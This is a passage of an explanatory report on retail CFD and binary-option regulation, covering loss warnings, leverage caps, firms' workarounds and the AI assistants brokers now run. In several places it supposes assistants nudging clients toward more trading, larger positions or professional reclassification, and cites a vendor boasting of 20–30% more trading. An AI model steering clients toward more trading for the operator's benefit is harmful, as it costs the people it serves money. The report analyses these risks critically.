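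Slowing people down may help more than telling them about the risks once. In online experiments on high-risk investments, Delias, Farghly and colleagues found that redesigned warnings made participants less likely to recommend the investment to a friend. Short passages of questions and answers had the same effect, and also reduced the number who declared themselves eligible to invest. The FCA's *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments* describes the sample as representative and made up of several thousand people, far more than the Italian one, but the participants were not investing their own money.

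The Indian data come from real markets but have no comparison group. India's securities regulator, SEBI, counted 20% fewer individual derivatives traders between December 2024 and May 2025 than a year earlier, but 24% more than two years earlier. The recent fall followed larger contract sizes and other restrictions, so it cannot be attributed to the login warning. The longer-term rise does not prove that the warning failed, because even more people might have traded without it. The effect of ESMA's warning in Europe is also hard to isolate, because the warning took effect on the same day as ESMA's leverage limits.

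A broker's loss percentage is also a poor measure of whether its warning works. If the warning persuaded half of all potential clients to stay away, and those people would have lost as often as the rest, 74% of the remaining accounts would still lose. A proper test would show the percentage to randomly chosen real traders and compare their accounts with those of traders who had not seen it. None of these studies did that. Brokers have the necessary data but, as Santorsola and colleagues note, keep them confidential.

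### Do brokers need clients who last?

A broker can argue that it has no interest in clients losing quickly, because it earns most from people who trade for years. Revenue figures from Plus500 and iFOREX partly support this, but ASIC's data show that few clients trade for that long.

ASIC counted 8,193 retail clients who first traded between July and September 2023. Of these, 5,329 traded in the next quarter, 3,706 in the one after that and 2,694 in the last quarter of the financial year, by which point 67% had stopped trading. The drop-out rate fell from 35% after the first quarter to 27% after the third. Clients who stay past the early months tend to stay longer, so they accumulate, and 82% of the year's retail clients had already been with their broker when the year began.

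A broker can probably recover the cost of acquiring clients despite this turnover. A new client who followed the Australian pattern would trade for an average of 2.4 quarters in the first year. At iFOREX's average revenue per active client, spread evenly over the year, that client would bring in about $1,060, well above the $695 acquisition cost. This calculation combines two markets and assumes that new clients bring in as much as established ones, so it is only a rough guide. ESMA listed the pressure to keep a "pipeline of new investors" among the sources of conflicts of interest in this business.

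The brokers' argument is therefore strongest for the minority of clients who would stay for years. A broker that takes the other side of its clients' trades has much less to lose from a bad outcome for the majority, who will soon leave anyway. The broker usually cannot know on the first day which group a client is in. But an assistant that asks about the client's savings, experience and plans could help it guess, and the broker could then treat the two groups differently.

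ASIC's figures don't show why people stopped. Some may have run out of money, while others may have sensibly decided that CFDs didn't suit them. An assistant that persuaded a losing client to quit would help that client but also raise the drop-out rate.

### What a loss rate cannot prove

A high loss rate does not imply bad advice. Under the terms of the $25 binary option, about nine in ten clients who guess at random will have lost money after 100 bets, even without advice. If an assistant encouraged some of those bets, it would have affected the loss rate, but nobody could tell by how much.

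Differences between clients are just as hard to separate from differences in advice. In Australia, 74% of new clients from paid advertising lost money, compared with 50% of those from introducing brokers, intermediaries who bring clients to a CFD provider. The gap is about ten standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the brokers' clients may have more money or experience than people who click on an advert. Among existing clients the gap was smaller, at 70% against 59%. Issuers placed 45% of new clients outside the named channels.

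If a CFD provider replaced its introducing brokers with online adverts, the loss rate among its new clients could therefore rise from 50% to 74% with no change in its advice. If it also launched an AI assistant that year, people might wrongly blame the assistant for the increase.

Loss rates are also hard to compare between brokers, because their clients may differ. Pound Sterling Live's *Even at Major UK Brokers, Most CFD Accounts Lost Money, Report Finds* lists loss rates from about 68% at IG and CMC Markets to 76% at Plus500 and over 81% at Swissquote. A client who moved from Swissquote to IG wouldn't necessarily have better odds. *Analysing CFD Retail Investors’ Performance in a Post MiFID II Environment* (Peshev, 2021), a study of client accounts at EU-regulated firms, found that having little money in the account, and tying up much of it as deposits on open positions, were among the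 biggest contributors to negative returns. A broker that attracts clients with small accounts may therefore have a high loss rate however careful its assistant is.

The loss rate also doesn't show how much clients lost. ASIC reported that 70% of wholesale clients, who give up some of the protections that retail clients have, lost money. The share was almost the same among retail clients, but the average wholesale loser lost about A$88,000, roughly 26 times as much as the average retail loser.

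According to Manupatra's summary of a SEBI study, the average losing trader in Indian futures and options lost more than 15 times what the average winner gained. In Australia, the average retail loser lost A$2,900 before fees, and the average winner gained A$3,500. An Indian trader who reads only that nine in ten lose would not learn how much larger the average loss is than the average gain. The longer notice in HSBC's *Risk Disclosures on Derivatives* also gives the average loss, close to ₹50,000, and the transaction costs that losers paid, a further 28% of their losses.

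### A test with a holdout group

A broker could measure an assistant's effect on clients' results by withholding it from a random selection of them, called a holdout group. Because selection is random, the two groups should have about the same mix of beginners, wealthy clients and people who came through adverts, and they trade in the same markets over the same months. A large difference in results would then be hard to explain by anything except the assistant.

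Suppose 10,000 clients have the assistant and 10,000 do not, and after a year 74% of the first group and 70% of the second have lost money. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.74 × 0.26 / 10,000 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0063

or 0.63 percentage points. The four-point gap is about six times that, far too large to be a plausible accident. It means that about 400 more clients lost money than would have done without the assistant, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 280 to 520.

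Smaller brokers would find it harder to detect a gap. ASIC's figure of 195,386 retail clients averages about 3,900 for each of the 50 licensed issuers. If a broker of that size split its clients evenly into two groups, a four-point gap between them would be about 2.8 standard errors, which is still fairly convincing. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap, a broker would need about 33,000 clients in each group. Small brokers could pool their results if they used the same assistant with the same instructions.

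The broker must compare all clients who were offered the assistant with all who were not, including those who never opened the chat or closed their accounts early. Clients who choose to ask for help may already be in trouble, so comparing users with non-users would bring back the problem that random selection solved. If 30% of the clients who were offered the assistant used it, and it had no effect on the others, a four-point gap between the two groups would mean an effect of about 13 points on those who used it.

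Even a well-run test can mislead if it counts only how many people lose. The following results are invented.

| Group | Share who lose | Average loser's loss | Average winner's gain | Average result per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70% | $3,000 | $2,500 | −$1,350 |
| Assistant that encourages larger positions | 70% | $4,500 | $3,000 | −$2,250 |
| Assistant that encourages smaller positions | 74% | $1,500 | $1,200 | −$798 |

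Encouraging larger positions costs the average client an extra $900, while encouraging smaller ones saves the average client $552. Yet the loss rate makes encouraging larger positions look harmless and encouraging smaller ones look bad. The broker therefore needs to measure the average result in money, after fees and across all clients.

A comparison of clients with and without the assistant should measure trading volume as well as profits and losses, because profits and losses vary so much between clients that they can hide a smaller harm. Suppose clients without the assistant trade an average of $200,000 a year at a fee rate of 0.05%, and the assistant persuades clients to trade 20% more, which costs them an average of $20 each in additional fees. If individual trading results have a standard deviation of $15,000, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 10,000 is about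 $212, far too large to detect a $20 effect. The additional $40,000 in volume is much easier to detect. Even if the standard deviation of volume is three times its average, the difference is nearly five standard errors. Volume matters especially with a fully hedged broker, which earns only from fees.

Volume is also less affected by correlation between clients' results. The standard errors above assume that those results are independent. If an assistant tells thousands of clients to buy gold, they will mostly win or lose together, and a lucky year for gold could make harmful advice look good. Repeating the comparison over several periods would help, as would checking whether clients with the assistant had crowded into the same trades.

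A holdout group of clients with no assistant can show how the assistant affected losses, but not why. A broker or regulator could add a third group, whose assistant runs on the same model without the operator's commercial instructions. If this group lost less than the clients whose assistant had the instructions, the instructions would be the likely cause. If both groups with an assistant lost more than the holdout group by the same amount, the more likely cause would be the model or how easy the assistant makes it to talk about the next trade.

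## What bans and trading limits changed

Court cases against brokers took years, and regulators couldn't tell from loss figures which firms were misleading their clients. Several regulators therefore restricted the products themselves, using a power called product intervention. It lets a regulator limit or ban sales of a type of financial product without proving that any particular firm broke the law.

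The first bans covered binary options. Israel's securities regulator stopped firms from offering them to Israelis in 2016, but companies such as Yukom kept selling them to foreigners from Israeli call centres until parliament banned that too in October 2017. Two months later, most of Canada banned selling individuals binary options that last less than 30 days.

The EU followed in 2018, when ESMA banned the sale of binary options to retail clients from 2 July and restricted CFDs from 1 August. According to ESMA's *Product Intervention*, it can act on investor protection grounds only if the concern is significant, existing EU rules don't address it, and national regulators haven't dealt with it adequately. Each measure lasts up to three months, though ESMA can renew it. Between March 2019 and April 2020, national regulators replaced the ban and the restrictions with their own measures, which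 can be permanent.

In Australia, ASIC restricted CFDs from March 2021 and banned binary options for retail clients from May 2021 until October 2031. The CFD order expires on 23 May 2027 unless ASIC remakes it, and the regulator planned to consult the industry on this during the 2025–26 financial year.

### The limits on CFDs

Retail clients in the EU can still trade CFDs, but under five rules. Britain adopted a very similar set, and Australia adopted the first four.

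| Rule | What it requires | What it was meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage cap | At most 30:1 on major currency pairs; 20:1 on other currency pairs, gold and major share indices; 10:1 on other commodities and indices; 5:1 on individual shares; 2:1 on cryptocurrencies | Small price moves that wipe out a deposit, and charges on positions far larger than the deposit |
| Margin close-out | The broker closes positions when the account falls below half the required deposit | Losing positions that use up the whole account |
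| Negative balance protection | A client cannot lose more than the money in the CFD account | Debts to the broker after a sudden price jump |
| Ban on incentives | No bonuses or gifts for opening an account or trading | Offers that draw people in and reward heavy trading |
| Loss warning | The broker states what share of its retail accounts lose money | Clients starting to trade without knowing how many others lose |

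A client who puts $1,000 into gold at the 20:1 cap holds a $20,000 position. The broker must close it once the account falls below $500, which happens if the gold price drops by about 2.5%.

Prices sometimes jump so fast that the broker can't close a customer's position before the loss exceeds the money in the account. This happened in January 2015, when Switzerland's central bank stopped holding down the franc's value against the euro. Negative balance protection makes the broker bear the excess loss.

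The first three rules work no matter what the broker or its AI assistant tells clients. However convincing the assistant is, the broker can't lawfully give a retail client 100:1 leverage on gold. But the assistant could still encourage the client to trade ten times a day at 20:1.

### Why ESMA let some binary options back

When ESMA renewed the binary options ban in September 2018, it exempted some of them. Under ESMA's *European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2018/1466* (2018), a firm could sell a binary option to retail clients if it met three conditions:

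- It ran for at least 90 calendar days from issue to maturity.
- It had a public prospectus, approved under EU rules.
- It left the provider with no market risk throughout its term, and neither the provider nor any company in its group made a profit or loss on it, apart from commissions, transaction fees and related charges disclosed beforehand.

ESMA's example was the inline warrant, which typically pays a fixed sum if a price stays within a set range until expiry. The decision separately exempted options whose lower payout was at least what the client had paid, because the client could not lose money on them.

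The third condition addresses the conflict of interest. Suppose a provider sells an option for €6.10 that pays either €10 or nothing, and buys an identical one from a bank for €6. It keeps €0.10 whether or not the option pays out. Without the hedge, it would make €6.10 if the option paid nothing and lose €3.90 if it paid out. ESMA reasoned that a hedged provider has no incentive to misreport the price that decides the bet or to speculate against the client, so the conflict is "significantly reduced". With this hedge, *h* is 1 in the profit formula and only the disclosed part of *fV* remains.

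ESMA said that no single condition would be enough to protect investors. The last column of the table suggests why.

| Condition | ESMA's reason for it | What could still go wrong if it were the only condition |
|---|---|---|
| A term of at least 90 days | Clients have time to form a view and less scope for rapid, repeated bets | An unhedged provider could misreport the final price to avoid paying |
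| An approved prospectus | Clients and a regulator can examine the provider's business model, its accounts and the product's risks | A provider could openly sell five-minute bets that clients lose on average |
| No market risk and no undisclosed profit | The provider's income barely depends on whether the client wins | A provider could still encourage constant betting and collect a fee each time |

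The evidence for the exemption was weaker than the reasoning. National regulators supervising hedged, long-dated binary options had found no reported cases of significant harm to individual retail clients, and Germany's BaFin had received no complaints about inline warrants. But a lack of complaints doesn't mean clients did well. ESMA also observed that providers who hedged tended to sell long-dated options, while those who didn't tended to sell short-dated ones. The lack of reported harm could therefore have come from the longer terms, the hedging, or the kind of people who bought the product.

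ESMA also worried that firms could get round the ban by issuing 90-day options with a barrier, the price at which the client wins or loses, very close to the current market price. Such a bet might be over within a day, and the client could then buy another. ESMA said that it and national regulators would watch for these products. The decision also prohibited anyone from knowingly and intentionally helping to get round the ban.

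FXCM's arrangement with HFT Co, its secret trading partner, shows why the condition about profit is so broad. The trader who ran HFT Co also owned it, so a rule covering only FXCM's trading positions, or only companies in its group, could have missed the arrangement. But HFT Co's payments to FXCM were not disclosed charges, so a currency trading rule with a similar profit condition would have caught them, provided someone had seen the contract.

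The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, copied the exemption from ESMA's temporary ban into its own indefinite ban, *Prohibition of Binary Options* (2019). The Dutch ban applies whatever a provider calls the product, and its explanation lists "digital options" and "one-touch options" among the other names in use. It also covers combinations of binary options, because a bet with three possible outcomes can be the same as two separate yes-or-no bets.

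### What a leverage cap did to American traders

The best evidence on leverage limits comes from an earlier American rule. In October 2010 the CFTC capped leverage for retail currency traders at 50:1 on major currency pairs and 20:1 on others. European regulators let brokers set their own limits, and the brokers almost always offered more than 50:1.

Heimer and Simsek (2017), in *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?*, used European traders as a comparison group. They got their data from a website that collected members' trading records directly from nearly 50 brokers. It had about as many American members as European ones, with similar characteristics and trading habits before the cap. The researchers calculated

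effect of the cap = (US after − US before) − (Europe after − Europe before)

This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a volatile month in the currency markets. It assumes that American and European traders would have followed the same trend without the cap. The two groups moved in parallel before the cap, and the researchers found no comparable effect when they repeated the test with false start dates.

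The cap reduced monthly trading volume by 23%. It also greatly reduced losses among the fifth of traders who had used the most leverage, though they still lost money very quickly. Before the cap, American traders in this group lost an average of 44% a month. The cap improved their monthly returns by 18 percentage points relative to traders who used little leverage, whose returns did not change significantly. An improvement of that size would cut a 44% monthly loss to 26%. After three months, $1,000 would shrink to about $405 instead of $176.

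The traders don't seem to have become better at predicting currencies. Rough calculations by Heimer and Simsek suggest that their returns before trading costs hardly changed, so most of the improvement came from trading less and paying less in trading costs. At a fee rate of 0.05%, a trader with $1,000 pays $100 to trade at 200:1 leverage but $25 at 50:1.

If most of the avoidable losses came from trading costs, a fully hedged broker could have caused much the same harm as one that took the other side of every trade, which also matters for the hedging exemption.

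The earlier *Can Leverage Constraints Help Investors?* (Heimer, 2014) compared American traders with other clients of the same brokers and also found that the American leverage cap could reduce individual traders' underperformance. Comparing clients of the same brokers makes it less likely that differences between American and European brokers explain the result. Still, people who share their trades on a website may not be typical traders, and the cap was looser than the later European ones.

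### What regulators' own figures show

ESMA's first review of the binary options ban covered only about three months. The twenty national regulators that responded to its survey had found few breaches and had licensed no new binary options sellers since ESMA announced the measures in March 2018. This shows licensed firms mostly obeyed the ban, but ESMA did not measure what former clients did with their money.

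In October 2025 the FCA said that Britain's CFD protections were worth between £267 million and £451 million and stopped nearly 400,000 people a year from risking more than their original stake. The figures come from the 2019 policy statement that introduced the restrictions, so they are a forecast of the annual benefit. The FCA has not shown that clients kept that much.

In Australia, an average of 515,000 clients traded each quarter in the 12 months before ASIC's CFD order took effect. In the 2023–24 financial year the average was about 119,000, a fall of 76%. ASIC said the causes could include its order, a resulting drop in foreign retail clients, and the high rate at which clients stop trading.

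The 76% fall may also have started from an unusually high point. ASIC's "before" period ran from April 2020 to March 2021, during the pandemic, when some CFD firms in Britain grew rapidly by targeting new customers. If the same happened in Australia, some of those clients would have left anyway. Without a comparison group like the one in the American study, nobody can say how much of the fall the order caused. Foreign clients may also have kept trading through brokers in other countries.

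The total also hides an increase among wholesale clients.

| Average clients trading per quarter | Year before the order | 2023–24 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 512,012 | 109,858 | −79% |
| Wholesale | 3,450 | 9,524 | +176% |

ASIC made the order in October 2020, five months before it took effect. The number of wholesale clients rose from 2,624 in the last quarter of 2020 to 7,938 in the first quarter of 2021. The timing strongly suggests that brokers or clients were preparing for the new limits, though some of the new wholesale clients may have had good reasons to qualify.

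The average number of wholesale clients rose by about 6,000, while the number of retail clients fell by 402,000. In 2023–24, wholesale clients made up 6% of all clients, but as a group they lost A$519 million after subtracting the winners' gains, compared with A$286 million for retail clients. A regulator that looked only at retail losses would miss most of the money that CFD clients lost.

### How firms got round the rules

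A British broker can give a client more leverage by reclassifying them as an "elective professional". The client has to meet certain criteria and ask for the change, but the regulator, the FCA, is concerned that firms use high-pressure techniques to get people to claim this status. In its letter to chief executives, *Our Contracts for Difference (CFD) Strategy* (2022), the FCA said that some firms had offered bonuses to clients who didn't meet the criteria.

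Professional clients can lose protection for their money as well as limits on leverage. According to the FCA's *Our Contracts for Difference (CFD) strategy* (2024), about 40% of firms in its CFD group held some professional clients' money under agreements that transfer ownership of it to the firm. If such a firm fails, these clients may not get all their money back. Two recent failures had left shortfalls.

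In Australia, five brokers accounted for most of the reclassifications in 2023–24. Some brokers promoted the benefits of professional accounts on their websites without making clear which protections clients would lose. ASIC has begun a separate review of how firms classify clients.

An AI assistant could suggest this kind of reclassification to more clients than a salesperson could call, because it could raise the subject with everyone who complained about the leverage cap. None of these regulators reports an assistant doing so. An investigator could check whether clients became professional clients soon after a chat about leverage, and what the assistant had told them about the protections they would lose.

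#### Offshore accounts and the 24 closures

Other firms direct British clients to a sister company in a country with weaker rules. ESMA saw a related problem in 2018, when companies outside the EU were approaching EU clients about binary options, although they could lawfully serve only those who had approached them first.

Social media promoters also send people to offshore firms. The FCA said that more than 90,000 people had lost about £75 million, or roughly £830 each, at one firm over four years after following promoters who offered trades to copy, managed accounts or daily tips.

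A British licence can help to sell offshore accounts. In its 2024 letter, the FCA said about 20% of the firms in its CFD group appeared to be doing little or no business. Some seemed to exist purely to give a wider corporate group the "halo" of FCA authorisation. A client abroad might see the FCA's name on a website but sign a contract with an offshore company, and so have no British protection.

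The regulator has since removed many firms. The summary of the FCA's *Twenty-four CFD firms closing in crackdown on misuse of UK authorisation* (September 2026) lists 21 as already closed since 2025, so the other three were presumably still closing. Investment Week's *FCA crackdown leads 24 CFD firms to cease operating since 2025* (2026) counts all 24 as closed.

Shome (2026) reports in *74 Brokers in the UK Can Offer CFDs to Retail Clients* that the FCA had 105 firms in its CFD group in December 2025, of which 74 could serve retail clients. The 24 closures equal 23% of that total, close to the share the FCA had described as largely inactive, though some of the firms may have closed before the count. If the closed firms were mostly the inactive ones, the closures should make the FCA's name harder to misuse but probably won't much reduce CFD trading in Britain.

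#### Margin discounts and substitute products

Some Australian brokers also undermined the leverage cap by offering margin discounts, which reduced the deposit required from clients who held opposite positions. Suppose a client holds $100,000 of gold CFDs that gain if the price rises and another $100,000 that gain if it falls. At 20:1 leverage, the two positions together require a $10,000 deposit. Some brokers based the deposit on the larger position only, which would reduce it to $5,000. Others based it on the difference between the two positions, so this client would need no deposit.

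If the client then closes one position, the other needs a full $5,000 deposit. The discount may also have stopped the margin close-out from working while the client was losing money. The practice may not be confined to Australia. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the FCA found wide differences in how British firms set deposits for matched positions, and poor disclosure of the cost of keeping those positions open.

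Firms also moved into products that the rules didn't cover. By September 2018, ESMA had noticed that binary options firms were starting to offer other speculative investments. National regulators later proposed measures on similar products, including turbos (the Netherlands in 2021 and Germany in 2025) and futures that can leave clients owing more money (Germany). Defining a banned product precisely makes the ban easier to enforce, but it also makes it easier for firms to see what they can still sell.

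### What Australian brokers knew about their clients

The rules on sales practices worked less well than the rules on leverage. Between October 2024 and December 2025, ASIC met each of 52 CFD issuers and asked them to show how they kept their products away from unsuitable customers. It found that most did little or no monitoring of clients' results once an account was open. They monitored accounts mainly to detect money laundering, for example by looking for large deposits.

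This was a choice, because the brokers already had the data. One ran a "vulnerable client dashboard" that updated every two hours and compared clients' losses with the wealth they had reported when they joined. Others knew applicants' income and savings but often didn't use this information to reject unsuitable ones.

ASIC also tested the sign-up process at 48 issuers. Some questionnaires only asked applicants to confirm that they belonged to the target market. Others prompted applicants to change unsuitable answers, although ASIC pointed out that this doesn't change their circumstances.

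After ASIC intervened, 44 issuers improved their questionnaires and 42 improved their monitoring. New systems included alerts for losses, deposits and withdrawals, and for words in client messages that might indicate distress. In December 2025 ASIC also temporarily barred a company trading as FXCM from issuing CFDs to retail clients, because the company's target market included people with only a medium appetite for risk. ASIC lifted the order after the company revised its target market.

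These are changes in procedure, and ASIC's loss data come from before the review, so later account data are needed to show whether clients are doing any better. A broker could use the new alerts to stop marketing to clients in distress, or to identify those who might deposit more money to recover a loss. An investigator would need to check what the broker, or its assistant, did after each alert.

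### Objections to the limits

Brokers' main practical objection is that tight limits drive clients to offshore firms, where they have no protection. The evidence of offshore selling makes this a serious point, but the FCA found that some British firms were sending clients there themselves, so part of the problem is conduct that regulators can punish. It is unclear how many clients moved offshore and how many stopped trading. The answer could change the assessment of the limits, since a client who moved from 30:1 leverage in London to 500:1 offshore is probably worse off.

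Less trading could also make markets more expensive for everyone who remains, because brokers might widen their spreads to make up for lost volume. Heimer and Simsek tested this by comparing the prices that retail traders paid with quotes from about 80 banks in the wholesale currency market. They found no evidence that the American cap had widened spreads.

Limits cost brokers money. After the American cap, brokers' capital above the regulatory minimum fell by about 25% compared with firms that did not offer retail currency trading. About 25 retail currency brokers were registered when the cap began, and four were left by the time of the study. Heimer and Simsek suspect that the cap sped up this decline, but did not show it. In Britain, Finance Magnates' *23 FCA-Regulated CFD Brokers With $9.3 Trillion Monthly Volume* describes a "triple squeeze" on CFD brokers from regulation. A rule meant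 to make clients pay less will unavoidably reduce brokers' income, but having fewer brokers could eventually weaken competition.

One argument against leverage limits is that adults who understand the risks should be free to use 100:1 leverage. Heimer and Simsek answer that two traders on opposite sides of a bet can't both be right about the price. The bet moves money from one to the other, and both pay the broker, so together they end up with less than if they hadn't traded. Limits can therefore make traders as a group better off even if the regulator has no idea which way the price will go.

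This argument works well for people who trade to make money. It is weaker for those who enjoy the excitement and regard the cost as the price of entertainment, because it gives that enjoyment no value. It also doesn't settle how strict a leverage cap should be. Banning 500:1 leverage could be right even if a 30:1 cap is too strict for someone with experience and plenty of savings.

Some critics would prefer better warnings to hard limits. Heimer and Simsek conclude that the leverage cap was more effective than a warning. They point to January 2010, months before the cap took effect, when the CFTC announced that it wanted to restrict leverage to protect traders. The announcement attracted attention but had no significant effect on trading volume, leverage or returns. Their conclusion is plausible, but an announcement about future rules is very different from a warning on a client's screen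 just before a trade, so better-designed warnings might still work.

### Prediction markets bring back the yes-or-no bet

Prediction markets sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, such as a team winning a match, and nothing if it doesn't. The payoff is essentially that of a binary option, but the other side is usually another trader, so the operator earns mainly from fees. Regulators disagree about how to treat these contracts. In October 2026 ASIC stated its position, without formally banning them, that they have "all the features of a bet" and that it was "not currently convinced" that offering them to retail clients was in the public interest, according to Finance Magnates' *ASIC Is Not Betting on Prediction Markets for Retail Clients*. It also warned that Australians who use offshore prediction markets have no protection under Australian law. The United States, where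 people can trade these contracts on regulated markets, is bringing them further into its ordinary derivatives rules. In November 2026 the CFTC adopted a rule that puts them under the reporting system used for futures, according to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Replaces 17 Prediction Market Waivers With One Reporting Rule*.

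## The AI assistants that brokers and betting firms now run

Bans and leverage caps restrict what brokers can sell, but brokers still have a lot of freedom in how they talk to clients, and many now use AI for some of that communication. The older assistants chat about markets. *Leverate Bundles AI Chat Assistant With a Back-Office View of Client Activity* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that the software vendor Devexperts has run an assistant called Devexa since 2019 and that Tiger Brokers launched TigerGPT in 2023. Assistants that can act on a client's account are newer. *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that at least ten retail brokers and platform vendors connected AI agents to live accounts between January and June 2026.

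A client may be talking to the broker's own assistant, to one the broker bought from a vendor, or to a general assistant such as ChatGPT that the client has connected to their trading account.

| | Broker's own assistant | Vendor's assistant | Client's general assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | TigerGPT; the in-house agent at Public, a US broker | Leverate, Bridgewise, Devexa | ChatGPT at IG; Claude and others at ThinkMarkets and Capital.com |
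| Who writes the instructions | The broker | The vendor, and the broker if it pays for control | The AI company and the client, sometimes with text from the broker's vendor |
| Who can read the conversations | The broker | The broker, if it pays for access | The client and the AI company |
| Who can place trades | The client; Public's agent proposes actions for approval | The client, in the case of Leverate's chat | The client and, at some brokers, the assistant |
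| Who earns | The broker, from trading | The vendor from the broker, and the broker from trading | The AI company from subscriptions, and the broker from trading |

### What vendors promise brokers

Vendors sell these assistants to brokers, so their marketing shows what they think brokers want. Devexperts' *Meet Devexa* advertises an assistant that can "encourage consistent trading", record clients' interests and let staff call clients while they are online. Devexperts also describes software that predicts which clients are about to leave, so that staff can contact the most valuable ones. Staff might use that contact to resolve a complaint or to talk a losing client out of quitting.

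Brokers were using AI to influence clients before the current assistants arrived. ASIC's *Review of online trading providers* (2023) found that some firms designed features expressly to increase trading and the fees it brings. Firms commonly outsourced the behavioural analysis behind these features, including analysis that used AI.

The most informative claim comes from Bridgewise, which sells an assistant called Bridget. In *Bridgewise Targets CFD Brokers with AI Tool, 300K Traders Already in Pilot* (Shome, 2025), its co-founder, Dor Eligula, said that one broker split about 300,000 clients into two equal groups and gave one group the company's tools. He said that group traded roughly 20% to 30% more than the other, and called this "the real value—for both the end user and the broker".

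This is essentially a test with a holdout group. If the split was random, chance can't explain the result. Even if the standard deviation of trading volume across clients were three times the average, a 20% gap between groups of 150,000 would be about 18 standard errors.

Eligula gave no figures on whether clients made or lost money, so the result supports only half of the claim about value. For clients who would otherwise trade $200,000 a year at a fee rate of 0.05%, the extra trading would cost each client $20 to $30 a year in fees, or $3 million to $4.5 million across the group. Clients could still have benefited if Bridget's analysis led to better trades. The broker presumably has the data to check this, but neither it nor Bridgewise has published an answer.

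Other reasons for caution are that Eligula was promoting the product, hadn't seen the latest numbers and didn't name the broker. But a vendor's boast to brokers about extra trading is at least good evidence of what the product is for.

### Leverate's free chat and paid record

Leverate is an Israeli company that supplies brokers with trading platforms and customer-tracking software under the brokers' own brands, much as Spot Option did for its partners. In June 2026, it launched an assistant that sits at the bottom of the trading screen. Clients can type a question or pick a suggested one, and the assistant answers in their own language with live charts and tables. Leverate describes the assistant as educational, and it can't place orders or move money.

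Brokers get the basic chat for free. The premium package adds what Leverate calls "visibility into trader intent": the topics, products and questions that interest clients, along with their message history and search activity. The company says brokers can use this to improve communication and support, keep clients longer and earn more revenue. It calls this back-office view the most significant part of the release. Chmiel reports that Leverate did not disclose the premium package's price.

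The premium package also gives the broker full control over the assistant, which could matter as much as the record. A broker that controls the suggested questions could offer "What is moving gold today?" or "How much have I paid in fees this month?" Both are reasonable questions, but the first is more likely to lead to a trade.

Leverate has since added technology from another vendor, WNSTN, to the product. It shows brokers in real time what clients are asking, researching and reacting to, according to MetaTrader's *Leverate Enhances Its AI Investments Assistant with WNSTN AI*. A separate partnership with the messaging company Convrs combines a client's trading activity and communication history in one profile, Finance Magnates reports.

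A record like this can protect a client or help the broker sell to one. The messages below are invented.

| What the client types | How a broker could protect the client | How a broker could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| "I've lost my rent money. How do I win it back?" | Stop all marketing and have trained staff call | Have a salesperson call about a "recovery" trade |
| "How do I close my account?" | Explain the steps and pay out promptly | Offer a personal account manager before processing the request |
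| "Why do I keep getting closed out?" | Explain leverage and suggest smaller positions | Suggest a larger deposit |
| "I get my bonus from work on Friday." | Do nothing | Send a trading idea on Friday afternoon |

After ASIC intervened, some Australian CFD issuers added keyword checks for distress. These checks are crude, because a client who writes "I'll make it all back tomorrow" might not use any word on the list. A language model reading the whole conversation would probably catch more such clients, and the broker could use it either to help them or to sell to them.

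Leverate's announcement mentions support for clients, but not the detection of distress or what brokers should tell clients about who reads their messages. It promotes client conversations to brokers as a source of revenue, though this doesn't show that any broker has misused the record of those conversations.

### General assistants connected to a trading account

Most of the new connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. It lets a broker connect its platform once and then accept many AI assistants. Brokers differ in how much they let the assistant do.

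| Broker | What the connected assistant can do | What the client must approve |
|---|---|---|
| IG Australia | Read positions, profits and losses, available margin and trading history | No orders through the assistant |
| Capital.com (Middle East) | Read the account and place trades | Each order, after a preview |
| ThinkMarkets | Read the account or, with full access, open, change and close trades | The client gives the instruction in the chat |
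| PrimeXBT | Read the account and prepare orders | Each order |
| eToro | Trade in a separate sub-account, starting at $200 | The money and the agent |
| Interactive Brokers | Monitor markets and submit orders | Each order in June 2026, but not since October |

In June, Interactive Brokers connected Claude to its 4.75 million customer accounts and sent every order the AI drafted to a tab for the client's approval. By late October, clients could give a connected AI instructions in plain language and let it submit orders without asking them to approve each one, according to Bulusu (2026), in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface*.

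At launch, none of the assistants in Chmiel's report could deposit or withdraw money, and PrimeXBT blocked withdrawals and transfers when it launched its connection in November. This limits the damage from a faulty or hijacked assistant and prevents an assistant from topping up an account after a loss. But where the assistant can trade, a client can make another trade without leaving the chat and has to go elsewhere to withdraw money.

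A client's own assistant has a clear advantage over one inside the broker's platform, because the broker doesn't write its main instructions. A client who has lost $600 on gold could ask Claude whether to stop, and the broker would have no direct control over the answer. *Capital.com enables MCP server plugin* (2026) stresses the broker's distance from the assistant by describing a tool that runs on the client's own computer and disclaiming legal liability for how the AI models behave.

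The separation isn't complete, however. Leverate (2026) released its own MCP connection in September, with instructions for the client's assistant. Under these instructions, the assistant should explain trading terms neutrally, decline requests for advice or predictions, and answer only about the connected account and the broker's own products. The first two instructions seem protective, but an assistant that follows the third literally won't tell a client that another broker charges less, or that an ordinary savings account might be a better place for the money. The client may think they are getting Claude's or ChatGPT's independent view.

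A broker can also encourage trading without influencing its AI assistant's answers. ThinkMarkets' connection is called ChelseaAI, and clients who trade more will receive more credits towards premium AI access, according to Shome (2026), in *ThinkMarkets Launches MCP Server*. ThinkMarkets has its headquarters in Melbourne and London, and both Australia and Britain ban gifts to retail clients for trading CFDs. Shome reports that ChelseaAI will be available worldwide, but not whether retail clients in those two countries will get the credits.

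Connected assistants also change who has the evidence. ThinkMarkets' chief executive told Shome that the broker doesn't keep track of sessions once they close, while ThinkMarkets' *Meet ChelseaAI* promises an audit log of every action. This suggests the broker would have a record of an order but not of the conversation that led to it. An investigator would have to get the conversation from the client or the AI company. Leverate marks every order that comes from an AI assistant, so a broker using its software could compare the results of those orders with the results of orders clients placed by hand.

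### Sorting clients by how much they are likely to lose

A broker can keep the other side of trades by clients it expects to lose money, and hedge trades by clients it expects to make money. Brokers call the first group of trades the B-book and the second the A-book.

Suppose two clients, Ann and Ben, each trade $1 million a year. Before fees, Ann loses $2,000 and Ben gains $2,000. The broker charges each of them 0.05%, or $500, and hedging either client costs it $200.

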